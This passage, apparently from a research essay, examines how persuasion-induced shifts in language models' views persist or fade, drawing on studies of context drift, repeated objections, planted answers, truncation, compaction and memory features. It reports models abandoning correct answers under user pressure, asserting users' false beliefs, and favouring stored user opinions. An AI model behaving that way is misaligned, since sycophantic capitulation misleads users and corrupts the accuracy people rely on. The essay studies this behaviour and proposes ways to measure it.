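Starting from $x_0 = 1$, this gives $x_k = p + (1-p)(1-a)^k$, which is the decay formula with $1-a = e^{-1/t}$. For $t = 8$, the view moves about 12% of the remaining distance to $p$ at every turn. On this reading, no part of the change is permanent. The level $p$ depends on what the conversation contains, so changing the contents should change $p$.

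*Drift No More?* (2025) reports a plateau in a different kind of change, context drift, which is the tendency of a model's output to move away from what its task requires as a conversation grows. In text-rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a benchmark of realistic multi-turn conversations, the drift settled around a finite level with some noise, and reminders shifted that level. Drift from a task is different from the fading of a persuaded view, so this result makes a plateau in that fading more plausible but does not show that there is one. None of the studies cited here contains a curve of a persuaded model's view at several delays after the persuasion stopped.

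### Curves recorded under pressure

Several studies plot models' answers over many turns, but the user keeps trying to change the model's view. Each turn is another attempt at persuasion, so these curves can't show how a changed view fades after the persuasion stops.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave GPT-4o medical cases with five possible answers. In each of the 216 cases it first answered correctly, they repeated the same objection for ten rounds. The objection was bare disagreement, disagreement from a physician, disagreement from a senior physician, a claim that other physicians agreed with the user, or a specific wrong answer. They tried all four wrong answers in every case, for a total of 864 trials in that condition.

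| Repeated objection | Ever changed answer | Rounds away from first answer | Changes of answer | Persistence ratio | Wrong at round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | 22.7% | 1.03 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 13.4% |
| Physician | 9.7% | 0.38 | 0.28 | 1.33 | 6.9% |
| Senior physician | 8.3% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 6.0% |
| Other physicians agree | 15.7% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.88 | 13.9% |
| Named wrong answer | 16.0% | 1.01 | 0.17 | 5.79 | 15.9% |

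Zhu and colleagues give no formula for the persistence ratio, but all five values equal, within rounding, the average number of rounds the model spent away from its first answer divided by the average number of times it changed its answer. For bare disagreement, this is 1.03/0.89, or about 1.16. Both averages cover all trials, including those in which the model never changed its answer.

The paper describes the changes under bare disagreement as usually short-lived, but about 59% of the trials that changed were still wrong at round ten, compared with about 99% when the challenge named a wrong answer. Across all trials, the model spent almost the same average time away from its first answer under bare disagreement (1.03 rounds) as under a named wrong answer (1.01). Among only the trials that changed, the averages were about 4.5 and 6.3 rounds. The large difference is in how often the model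 changed its answer in those trials, which was about four times under bare disagreement and about once under a named answer.

A low ratio is more a sign that the model changes its answer often than that it quickly returns to its original view. With five options, some of these changes may have been from one wrong answer to another.

The wording of the objections probably explains much of this. "I believe you are wrong" challenges whatever answer the model has just given, so after the model switches, the same sentence pushes it off the new answer too. When the user instead names a wrong answer, the user and the model agree after the switch, and each further round supports the new view. The ratio of 5.79 comes from a condition in which the user restated the new answer before every reply. It may be a poor guide to what GPT-4o would answer once the user moved on to something else, which the experiment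 didn't test. The experiment also had no condition in which the model got ten neutral requests to answer again, so some of the changes could be ordinary variation.

Repeated pushes changed more answers than a single push. In another of the paper's experiments, telling GPT-4o once that it was wrong and suggesting a specific wrong answer changed 1.2% of its correct answers. Ten rounds of suggesting a specific wrong answer changed 16.0%.

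*Jagged Judges* shows that the share of verdicts surviving repeated challenges levels off unless the challenges adapt to the judge's replies. Averaged over nine models, about 80% of the original verdicts survived mild doubt, a counterargument or a claimed expert's opinion, and repeating the same challenge after the second turn barely lowered that share. A made-up consensus of three reviewers immediately lowered it to about 73%, and it leveled off around the fourth turn. When another model wrote each challenge in response to the judge's latest reply, the share started at about 80% and kept falling, to roughly 50% at turn ten.

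The paper attributes the plateaus to a fixed challenge flipping the vulnerable items early and leaving few others that it can flip. This is the case discussed earlier, in which some claims change fully and others not at all. A model that had become more resistant would produce the same plateau, but then the new arguments in the adaptive challenge should not have kept flipping items.

*SPINE* also uses an adaptive user, played by a language model, who never gives up a false belief. It counts a collapse when the model under test asserts that belief as a general truth. For questions with a false premise, Gemini 3.1 Pro had collapsed in 51% of conversations by turn 5, 93% by turn 10 and 97% by turn 25. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 25%, 45% and 65%. These rates include cases in which the model didn't state the correct position even at the start (6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT). Each conversation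 ends at its first collapse, so the curves can only rise and don't show whether a model would have corrected itself later.

The study does provide some evidence about recovery from a milder failure, the "soft cave", in which the model stops stating the correct fact and mostly goes along with the user but doesn't assert the false belief. GPT-5.6 Terra did this at least once in 46 of its 100 false-premise conversations, for a total of 103 turns. Of the 35 conversations that never collapsed, 21 contained a soft cave. The other 25 conversations with soft caves had at least one such turn each, which leaves at most 78 turns for these 21, an average of fewer than four per 25-turn conversation. In most of the 21, the model must have returned to a firmer answer while the user was still arguing. This suggests that partial concessions can be brief even under pressure, at least in conversations where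 the model never collapses.

The persistence figure from *SycEval* belongs with these results, as do the curves from Tan and colleagues. They found that GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of professional and academic questions fell from 56% to 27% over three misleading appeals. Their hidden stance checks would work just as well after the appeals had stopped. A tester could save the transcript from any of these experiments after the last attempt at persuasion, then add branches of distractor turns to measure how much of the changed view remains.

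### Turns and weeks

A model's decay curve can't be used to tell whether the model holds a new view longer than people do. Researchers who study whether persuasion lasts in people often contact the participants again after days or weeks, while the decay curve is measured in turns, and there is no way to convert weeks into turns.

During a month, a person sleeps, forgets most of the wording of the argument, hears other opinions and perhaps tells a friend about the conversation. A language model does nothing between turns, so a month's break in a chat leaves the transcript unchanged. But software can run a hundred distractor turns in a few minutes, and the model's view may change a great deal in that time.

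*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) studied 266 participants, most of whom debated controversial topics with a chatbot, and recorded both sides' positions before and right after the conversation. The people's opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot moved toward the position of the person it was talking to. The study shows how easily each side moved, but not which would still hold its new position later.

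The closest human equivalent of a distractor test is having a participant do unrelated puzzles for a few minutes in the same sitting, with the argument still in front of her. A follow-up weeks later is more like a new session, because she returns without the transcript and has only her memory of it.

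## How much of the original exchange stays visible

A tester can control exactly what text a language model is given. She can remove either the argument or the model's "yes" from the transcript and ask the question again. Researchers don't have this control with human participants, because they can't choose which parts of an argument a returning participant remembers.

### Deleting the argument or the agreement

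Suppose a model still accepts the claim about promises after eight trivia questions. To find out how much of this is due to the argument and how much to the model's own earlier "yes", the tester makes four copies of the transcript. One keeps both the argument and the agreement, one keeps only the argument, one keeps only the agreement, and one keeps neither. The tester then asks about the claim again at the end of each copy. The acceptance rates below are invented.

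| | Agreement kept | Agreement deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Argument kept | 60% | 45% |
| Argument deleted | 35% | 10% |

The argument raises acceptance by 35 points without the agreement (from 10% to 45%) and by 25 points with it, an average of 30. The agreement raises acceptance by 25 points without the argument and by 15 points with it, an average of 20. In this example, the argument has a larger effect than the record of having agreed, but the agreement alone still has a large effect.

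The *interaction* measures whether the two depend on each other:

$$I = p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{argument only}} - p_{\text{agreement only}} + p_{\text{neither}}.$$

Here it is 60 − 45 − 35 + 10, or −10 points. A negative value means the argument and the agreement overlap, so either one partly makes up for the loss of the other. A positive value means each works better when the other is present. That could happen if the model treats a "yes" as a considered answer when it follows an argument, but as a mistake to be corrected when nothing comes before it.

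The interaction is harder to measure than the two average effects because the errors in all four rates add up. With 200 independent trials in each cell, the 95% margin is about ±6 points for each average effect and about ±12 for the interaction, so the true interaction could easily be zero even though the estimate is −10.

The interaction can also be negative just because acceptance can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model accepts the claim 40% of the time with neither text present, and each text multiplies the odds of acceptance by six. Either text alone raises acceptance to 80%, and both together raise it to 96%. The interaction is −24 points, although neither text weakened the other's effect on the odds. A tester with rates this high should also calculate the interaction in odds.

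A tester who deletes the argument should replace it with a neutral passage of the same length, so that the number of turns and the distance to the last question stay the same. If the model agreed by writing "Yes, because others have to be able to rely on it", its reply repeats the argument, and that copy remains after the original is deleted. Asking for a one-word answer avoids this. The tester must also delete any encrypted reasoning attached to the reply, since it may contain both the reasons and the conclusion.

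The tester can also write the model's agreement herself and insert it into transcripts where the model never agreed. The experiment can then include every claim, even those on which the argument failed, which removes the bias that comes from studying only the successes.

### Showing a model its earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured what a visible earlier answer does on factual questions. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given town. They then sent the question again with the first exchange above it, either intact or with "xx" in place of the answer. The second prompt also gave advice from another model, which agreed, disagreed or was itself blanked out. (There was no other model. The researchers made up its answers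 and its stated accuracy.)

Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 versions of this set-up. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank or agreed with it, Gemma never switched, even though the researchers sampled at temperature 1, which allows variation.

The hidden version also included an odd instruction saying that "xx" had replaced the model's answer, which may explain some of the gap. Still, seeing just the letter of its earlier answer, without any reasons, seems to have kept the model from changing it. A distractor test that leaves the "yes" visible may therefore mostly measure repetition.

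How far this carries over to moral views is uncertain. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues) points out that questions with right answers do not separate a model's consistency from its ability at the task. If Gemma knows a town's latitude, it will give the same answer whether or not it sees its first one, but if it is guessing, hiding the first answer makes it guess again. A question about promises has no agreed answer to recall. Kumaran's prompts also contained only one earlier answer, not two conflicting ones.

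### Planting an answer

Wang and Koch used moral dilemmas. In their control trials, they reminded the model of its real previous answer without presenting an argument. They don't report these trials separately in any table, so the effect of the reminder alone is unknown.

The planted-answer trials show how strongly a statement about a model's earlier answer can influence its current one. The model was given a false "previous answer", always a position it had considered but not preferred, and had to choose a position and justify it. The planting counted as successful if the planted position became more probable than the model's usual one. In further trials, the same answer was attributed to the user or to another AI.

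| Model | "Your" previous answer | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

The first three models adopted as their own most of the answers they read, although they had never given those answers. The other five did this far less often, but they aren't necessarily hard to influence. One of them, GPT-5.4, adopted a planted position 85% of the time when the prompt told it to consider that position carefully. It may have treated this as an instruction to adopt the position.

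Wang and Koch also varied two features of the planted line, the opening "Note that" and the word "your", in the same four-cell design as above. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 80.6% of trials with both, 13.3% without "your", 24.2% without "Note that" and 10.8% with neither. By the formula above, the interaction is about +54 points, so for this model nearly all of the effect required both. The 80.6% figure comes from only 31 trials, but even the low end of its margin, 63%, leaves a large positive interaction. Reporting the agreement in the user's message ("you said earlier that...") is therefore a different experiment from leaving it in the model's own turn, and the exact words could matter a great deal.

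When Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original preference, the planted position still led in 26 to 47% of trials in seven of the eight models. They attribute this to commitment, meaning that the model defends a position because it adopted it a round earlier. But they send the counterargument in a separate request that repeats the planted line and omits the model's own reply, so the model has no record of having adopted the position. It sees the same false reminder with an argument against it, and the percentages measure how often the reminder's effect survives that argument. Including the model's own justification in the request would test commitment.

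The result is also weaker than Wang and Koch suggest. They write that the counterargument dislodged planted positions in only a minority of cases, but their percentages imply that it dislodged most of them in every model except Qwen-2.5.

### Debates and long reading

Geng and colleagues left the whole exchange in the context and measured how much it changed the models' views. Two assistants from different companies debated each topic for ten rounds, arguing opposite sides. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one assistant would grant and the other would refuse. In a one-sided version, one assistant tried to persuade the other with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy.

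Other trials had no persuader. Models answered 51 political survey questions before and after either reading up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing or researching the same subjects on the web.

The researchers recorded which of two opposing statements the model chose and how it acted in a task where each available action implied a side. For example, someone who supports veganism might be expected to book a vegan restaurant. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side an action implied. The table gives the percentage that shifted.

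| Model | Debate: statements | Debate: actions | Reading: statements | Reading: actions | Research: statements | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
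| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

We can't tell how much of GPT-5's 54.7% came from the opponent's arguments and how much from its own agreement, because ten rounds of debate leave both the arguments and GPT-5's replies, including any concessions, in the context. The reading task comes closer to the condition with the argument and no agreement, because the text contains no statements by the model. But subtracting the reading figure from the debate figure wouldn't isolate the effect of agreement, since the two tasks used different questions and very different texts.

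One-sided persuasion with facts raised GPT-5's figure to 72.7%. On a scale from 0 to 100, its answers moved an average of 29.2 points after debate and 29.4 after persuasion. The facts seem to have moved more answers across the midpoint with almost no change in the average movement.

Statements and actions often disagreed. After web research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its statements and 9.9% of its actions, so a stance probe alone would have shown almost no change. Geng and colleagues conclude that a model can change what it does without changing what it states. Part of this gap could be noise, because choosing an action leaves more room for chance than choosing between two sentences. In the comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4, the choice of persuasion technique clearly affected statements (p = 0.004) but had no detectable effect on actions (p = 0.98). This could be because many of the actions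 changed for reasons unrelated to the persuasion, or because all the techniques changed actions equally well.

Over two to ten rounds of one-sided persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their statements early, while their actions kept shifting further. When the models instead read texts of 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens, longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. Progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all, perhaps because the models had less room to move in that direction. Before reading anything, they gave the conservative answer to only 18 to 41% of the survey questions.

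Web research changed the model's statements less than reading did. The researchers suggest this is because research agents often keep short excerpts and notes instead of whole documents, partly for copyright reasons. A model that has "read" a book through such an agent may have very little of the book in its context.

Grok 4 had the 80,000 words only in its context. Geng's own summary of the study, AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), makes this clear later on but opens by describing the model as "trained" on them. The summary also describes the changes as moving in consistent directions. They did follow the text on average, but many must have canceled out, because 18.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's statements changed after reading while its net movement toward the text's side was under 10 points for either kind of material. The main experiments didn't include a neutral text of the same length, which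 would have shown how many changes to expect anyway.

### Which sentences did the work?

To find out what in the reading caused the shift, Geng and colleagues scored every sentence by how similar its meaning was to each survey topic. They then masked the 10, 50, 100 or 200 most similar sentences and had the model read the rest. In a second version, the model read only the most similar sentences. Each condition used three texts and ten topics. After reading the full text, Grok 4 shifted in 90.0% of cases when the text was conservative and 70.0% when it was progressive.

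| Sentences selected | Conservative text without them | Those sentences alone | Progressive text without them | Those sentences alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| 50 | 83.3% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 53.4% | 73.3% |

Masking had no consistent effect. Masking 100 sentences of progressive writing went with a larger shift, and masking 200 with a smaller one. Three texts and ten topics make 30 cases, so each case is worth 3.3 percentage points and most of these differences reflect only a few cases. DeepSeek-V3.1's figures are even less informative, since with the full texts it shifted in only about five of 30 conservative cases and three of 30 progressive ones.

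Geng and colleagues infer that the broad framing of the texts caused the shifts, rather than specific information about the topics. They give two reasons: removing the relevant sentences didn't reliably reduce the shift, and those sentences alone produced a smaller shift. For Grok 4, the second reason conflicts with their own table, in which fifty sentences alone produced exactly the same shifts as the full texts, and ten produced most of them.

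So the selected sentences were enough to move Grok 4 but weren't needed. This is the strongest kind of negative interaction, in which either the selected sentences or the rest of the book can produce the full effect alone. Broad framing would explain this, as would a book that repeatedly makes the same case. At 20 words per sentence, an 80,000-word book has about 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 of them leaves 95% of the book, including any arguments that the similarity score missed. The researchers note that the score captures similar meaning better than it captures relevance.

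Testing fifty sentences picked at random from the same book would help decide between the two explanations. If they moved Grok 4 as much as the fifty most relevant ones, framing would be the better explanation. If they moved it much less, the information about the topic would matter. More typical cases would also help, since Grok 4 shifted on only 27.2% of questions in the main reading experiment, far below the 70 to 90% here.

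Geng and colleagues asked their questions as soon as the debate or reading ended, so their results don't show how long the shifts last. They list persistence and decay as open questions. Their masked texts would suit a persistence test, because a tester could follow each version with the same distractor turns and see whether a shift produced by ten sentences fades faster than one produced by a whole book.

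### Text that drops out or gets lost

Chat software may remove earlier messages from the model's input without notice, even when the tester hasn't deleted anything. When a conversation exceeds the model's context window, some programs return an error, while others drop the oldest messages and continue. The user can still scroll up and read the original argument, so nothing on the screen shows that the model no longer receives it.

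Silent truncation usually removes the oldest text first, so a transcript can move through several of the four cells in order as the conversation grows. Suppose the software allows 3,500 tokens for the conversation. The first question and the "no" take up 50 tokens, the argument 400, the repeated question and the "yes" 50, each trivia exchange 150, and the final question 50. Everything fits with up to nineteen trivia exchanges. The twentieth pushes out the "no", the twenty-first the argument, and the twenty-third the "yes".

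With the rates from the first table, and assuming the lost "no" makes no difference, acceptance stays at 60% through twenty exchanges, falls to 35% for the next two, and then drops to 10%. A tester who measured after 16, 21 and 32 exchanges would record 60%, 35% and 10%, which looks like steady fading. One way to check whether the software is removing text is to track the input token count that the provider reports for each request. If the count stops rising while the conversation continues to grow, something is being removed.

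Text that remains in the context can still lose influence. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they didn't use their context uniformly and became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells software that retrieves selected text for models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its tests also measured performance on tasks rather than the strength of an opinion. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that an argument has the same influence wherever it appears in a long transcript.

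The argument's position in the context could make its effect fall and then partly recover as the conversation grows. This could happen if the model makes better use of text near the beginning and end of its context than of text in the middle. Suppose 3,000 tokens of other conversation come before the argument. The argument starts near the end of the context, is in the middle after 3,000 tokens of trivia, and is about a tenth of the way in after 27,000. To check for this, the tester can hold the total length fixed and move the argument and the model's agreement together to different places in the transcript.

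### The same model in two products

Two products that run the same model can give opposite results because they send it different text. One may resend the entire transcript, while the other sends at most 3,500 tokens of it. After 32 trivia questions, the model might accept the claim about promises in the first product but reject it in the second, where the original exchange no longer fits. A third product might replace the old turns with a summary.

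The developer's instructions can also differ between products. If a product tells the assistant not to take sides on moral questions, its answers may hardly change, leaving little to persist. Products differ in whether they pass along reasoning from earlier turns and whether they insert notes from past sessions.

A persistence result therefore describes a model together with the software around it. The best way to disclose the visible context is to publish the exact request sent at every probe. Where privacy or a closed product rules that out, a report should give at least the following:

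- the product or interface, the model version, the dates and the sampling settings
- the developer's instructions, or a statement that the tester couldn't see them
- which parts of the exchange the model could read at each probe, including its first answer, the argument, its agreement and any earlier probes
- what replaced any deleted text, and whether the agreement appeared in the model's own turn or in a message about it
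- the number of tokens before the argument, in the argument, and between the argument and the probe
- the limit on conversation length, what the software does when a conversation exceeds it, and how many trials did
- whether earlier reasoning, summaries, stored notes or retrieved documents could enter the context

Someone testing a consumer app often can't find out several of these details. They can still report how the product behaved, but they can't tell whether a view faded even though the argument was still in the model's context or because the app had removed it.

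## Summaries and stored memories

When a product summarizes old turns instead of just deleting them, it gives the model new text. The summary may contain an accurate account of the model's changed view, a firmer version than the model gave, or no mention of it. Whether the model then accepts or rejects the claim about promises depends partly on which of these the summary contains.

### How compaction works

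Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two ways to start compaction. In one, the developer's software asks for a summary, Claude writes it on Anthropic's servers, and the software includes it at the start of the next request in place of the turns it covers. In the other, the server starts compaction itself when the input reaches a token count set by the developer (the minimum is 50,000). From then on, the server drops everything before the summary. Developers can also replace the default summary instructions with their own and compact a conversation more than once as it grows.

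Developers can keep the last few turns word for word when compacting a conversation. If compaction happens soon after the argument about promises, the model's context might contain only a summary of the argument but still include the model's "yes" in full. The test would then measure the effect of that agreement more than the effect of the summary.

OpenAI also compacts conversations at a token threshold or on request. This produces an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". OpenAI says the item isn't meant for people to interpret, so a tester can't check whether it includes any promises.

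Compaction is common in long sessions. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, cites an analysis of 13 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Sessions that needed compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens, and the median compaction removed 72.8% of the context.

Default settings for summarizing vary a lot between products. According to Satish and colleagues, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, summarizes the older half of its log once the log holds 80 events. Google's Gemini CLI starts summarizing when the context window is half full and keeps the most recent 30% of the history. Anthropic's Claude Code summarizes only when the window is almost full and keeps nothing word for word.

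What a summary keeps also depends on the summarizer's instructions. In their own experiments, Satish and colleagues asked for the task, the files involved, errors, decisions and remaining work. That list suits coding, but it leaves out what the model thinks about a question and how sure it is. A summarizer with these instructions might list the model's answer about promises as a decision, or omit it as irrelevant to the task.

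### How memory features work

A memory feature carries text into a new session. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how stored memories affect later answers, describe the usual design. While the user chats, or when the session ends, software extracts short statements and saves them. At the start of the next session, it puts them in the system prompt, which is text the model reads before the user's first message. In the simplest version, the model receives

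$$p = [\,\mathcal{M}_u \,\|\, q\,],$$

where $\mathcal{M}_u$ is the full list of statements saved for user $u$, $q$ is the new question, and the bars mean that the software joins the two texts. The old conversation itself is not part of $p$. (This account rests partly on system prompts that outsiders extracted from ChatGPT and Claude, so the products may differ in detail.)

People can write such notes too. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads a file of project notes before the user's first prompt. A tester can use a file like this to put any note into a new session.

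Memory features mostly save facts about the user and the user's preferences. After the debate about promises, such a feature therefore seems more likely to save "the user believes that promises bind even in hard cases" than "the assistant changed its view". If the model accepts the claim in the next session, it may only be agreeing with the user's saved belief.

### Four summaries of one exchange

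In a hypothetical example, the model accepts the claim 10% of the time before the argument and 60% of the time right after. It replies to the argument that it leans toward agreeing, because people need to be able to rely on promises in hard cases, but that it isn't sure this holds when a life is at stake. Compaction then replaces the exchange with one of four summaries.

| What the summary keeps | Text of the summary | Accepts the claim afterwards |
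|---|---|---|
| View only | The assistant agrees that a person must keep a promise even when breaking it would prevent serious harm. | 80% |
| View with reasons | The assistant agrees that a person must keep a promise even when breaking it would prevent serious harm, because a promise is worth something only if others can rely on it in hard cases. | 85% |
| View with reservations | The assistant leans toward agreeing that a person must keep a promise even when breaking it would prevent serious harm, but isn't sure this holds when a life is at stake. | 50% |
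| Neutral record | The user and the assistant discussed whether a person must keep a promise when breaking it would prevent serious harm. | 12% |

If the control stays at 10%, the fraction of the argument's effect that remains is 140%, 150%, 80% or 4%, even though the model, the argument and the delay are the same in each case.

With the view-only summary, the probe tests whether the model repeats a position the summary attributes to it. Wang and Koch planted answers and found that some models repeat even positions they never took. The view-only summary also changed "leans toward agreeing" to "agrees", which could explain why acceptance rose from 60% to 80% without any new argument.

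If a summary or stored memory includes the reasons for the changed view, the model reads a short version of the argument and may be persuaded again. A high acceptance rate then doesn't show whether the model kept its view or formed it again. The tester can tell these apart by trying a version that gives the reasons but leaves out the assistant's agreement.

The summary with reservations is the most faithful of the four, and the probe tests whether the model can retain a qualified view. Repeated answers or a rating scale would show this better than a single yes-or-no answer. The tester should compare the result with the 60% measured right after the argument.

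The neutral record contains neither the view nor the reasons, so the probe tests whether merely mentioning the topic affects the answer. A return to about 10% is what an empty context would also produce. (A note that states the conclusion without mentioning any conversation is a different test again.)

### How reservations get lost

A summarizer that has to save words is likely to cut phrases such as "leans toward" and "isn't sure". In *Explicit, Not Longer*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Kwon (2026) measured this kind of loss for reported claims. In one example, a patient's son said the patient was allergic to penicillin, and nobody had checked this against the records. Kwon calls such information about a claim's source and certainty its "standing".

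Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects such as office projects, medicine and news. Each claim had two versions with the same content, one giving the claim's standing in labeled fields ("SOURCE:", "CERTAINTY:") and the other giving it in a parenthetical aside. A model then had to compress eight notes, the claim and seven unrelated ones, into at most 25 words or at most 12. Kwon ran every claim three times at each limit, for 360 trials per form and model. A second call to the same model, which was given neither the original note nor its form, judged whether the compressed text presented the claim as qualified, presented it as plain fact or omitted it. The plain-fact figures below were calculated by subtracting Kwon's other counts from the total.

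| | Standing survived | Stored as bare fact | Claim dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, labeled field | 30.3% | 14.4% | 55.3% |
| Haiku 4.5, aside | 14.4% | 22.2% | 63.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5, labeled field | 56.1% | 8.1% | 35.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, aside | 40.8% | 25.0% | 34.2% |

On both models, claims kept their standing about 15 percentage points more often with labels than with asides. Labels did better for 37 claims on Haiku and 30 on Sonnet, while asides did better for 2 and 8. Sonnet dropped about as many claims in either form, so labels mainly kept it from storing claims as bare fact. On Haiku, about half of the gain came from dropping fewer claims. At the 25-word limit alone, Haiku was more like Sonnet. It stored 11% of labeled claims and 28% of claims with asides as bare fact, and dropped 45% and 52% respectively.

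Among the claims that made it into the compressed text, 61% of those that began with an aside had lost their standing on Haiku and 38% on Sonnet. With labels, the figures were 32% and 13%.

Kwon then tested which feature of the labeled form was responsible by changing the text in smaller steps.

| Change to the text | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add labels to standing already on its own lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
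| Move the aside onto its own lines, without brackets | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Remove the brackets only | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Turn the unbracketed text into full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Keep the aside and add an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points. Labels helped both models, full sentences helped only Haiku, and extra length helped neither. Kwon therefore doesn't name a single mechanism. Scores from a separate program that uses no language model also showed that labeled claims did better overall. But the program can't detect a label such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", so the estimate for labels alone depends on a language model's judgments. The program's scores also reversed the sign of the length effect for both models, so Kwon concludes only that padding doesn't help, not that it hurts.

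An earlier version with ten claims, all about office work, had failed to show the effect. The difference was 3.7 points on each model, with margins of error that included zero. Kwon had concluded that the effect disappeared when claims were the unit of analysis and that it differed between model families. The test with 60 claims showed that both conclusions were wrong. To check that the new claims hadn't produced this result by luck, Kwon wrote 60 more and published a prediction before testing them on Haiku. Standing survived in 28.6% of trials with labels and 13.1% with asides. It survived more often with labels for 38 claims and more often with the aside for 1.

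The replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but Kwon wrote all the claims, and both models come from Anthropic. Kwon checked the model's judgments by labeling 50 compressed texts by hand and agreed with it on 86% of them, but that sample is too small to rule out a large bias. The word limits were also severe. Eight notes in 25 words leaves about three words each, and Kwon reports only a small effect under looser limits.

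Kwon tested how compaction affects the qualifiers on reported claims, not those on a model's own changed view. Compaction could plausibly strip the reservations from a changed view too, because "isn't sure" and "unconfirmed" are similar qualifiers and a summarizer can save words by cutting either one. But this is an inference. Ordinary compaction leaves much more room than Kwon's test did, and a summarizer might treat the assistant's position differently from hearsay.

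If the result does carry over, the two kinds of loss would bias a persistence test in opposite directions. The model would seem to have reverted if a summary dropped the view, and would seem more convinced than it was if the summary dropped only the reservations. Suppose acceptance starts at 60%. Half the summaries then omit the view, which leaves acceptance at 10%, and the other half state it without reservations, which raises acceptance to 80%. The average is 45%, so a tester would see a moderate fade even though no summary recorded the view as the model had expressed it.

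Labels may not be enough to preserve a view with reservations. The labeled form did worst on claims whose sources disagreed, where it had almost no advantage on Sonnet. This was apparently because a single "SOURCE" field had to hold two conflicting accounts. A view that gives weight to both sides of a question might pose the same problem. Separate lines for the view, the reason and the reservation could help, but Kwon didn't test a format with room for more than one source.

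The more often a conversation is compacted, the more likely a reservation is to be lost. Du calls the gradual loss of rare details "summarization drift". In Du's example, which is an illustration and not a measurement, an instruction never to call a company's live database directly survives the first summary but is gone by the third. If each summary keeps a reservation with probability 0.8, about 51% of reservations (0.8³) remain after three rounds. A later summary can't restore what an earlier one left out unless the software also kept the original turns.

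### The user's opinion or the model's view

PersistBench measures how strongly notes about a user can affect a model's answers when nobody has argued with the model. In 200 of its tests, the model receives notes about a user, including the user's beliefs, and then a question that calls for an objective answer. Another model judges whether the reply inappropriately favors those beliefs.

Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues counted a test as failed if any of three replies failed, which raises the rate. For single replies, the median was about 87%, and rates ranged from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 99% for Grok 4. The researchers also built the tests by searching for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary chats.

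The controls are more informative than the totals because they show that the content of the notes caused much of the effect. In a sample of 50 tests, giving models notes from a different test lowered failure rates from 59–100% to 6–42%. Five models that were given no notes at all still failed about 30% of tests on average. Some of those failures may be coincidental, since the judge could still see the notes and might have marked a reply as agreeing with a belief the model had never read.

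The researchers also placed some of the questions at the end of short conversations about unrelated subjects, and the failure rates stayed close to the original ones. This is expected because the notes remain in the system prompt throughout the conversation. A distractor test in a product with memory could therefore show a flat decay curve even if the model had never changed its view.

To tell the two apart, a tester can write notes recording the assistant's and the user's positions on the claim about promises, using all four combinations of acceptance and rejection across sessions. If the model's answers follow the user's recorded position regardless of the assistant's, the model is deferring to the user. If they follow the assistant's recorded position even when the user disagrees, deference can't explain the result, although the model may still only be repeating what the note attributes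 to it. The balance will probably differ between models, as it did with Wang and Koch's planted answers.

It also helps if the user says at the start that she doesn't hold the view she is about to argue for. The tester should then check what the memory feature saved, because it could still have recorded the argument as the user's opinion.

Some products fetch only the notes that look relevant to the new question, so a view can also vanish because its note wasn't fetched. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passed a note to the model only if its text was similar enough to the question. As they made the filter stricter, the average rate at which the model failed by deferring to stored beliefs fell from 88% to 14%. But in tests where the model needed a note to answer well, the failure rate rose from 20% to 97%. A tester who sees a view disappear in such a product needs to know whether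 the software fetched the note.

### A sound test of a summarized view

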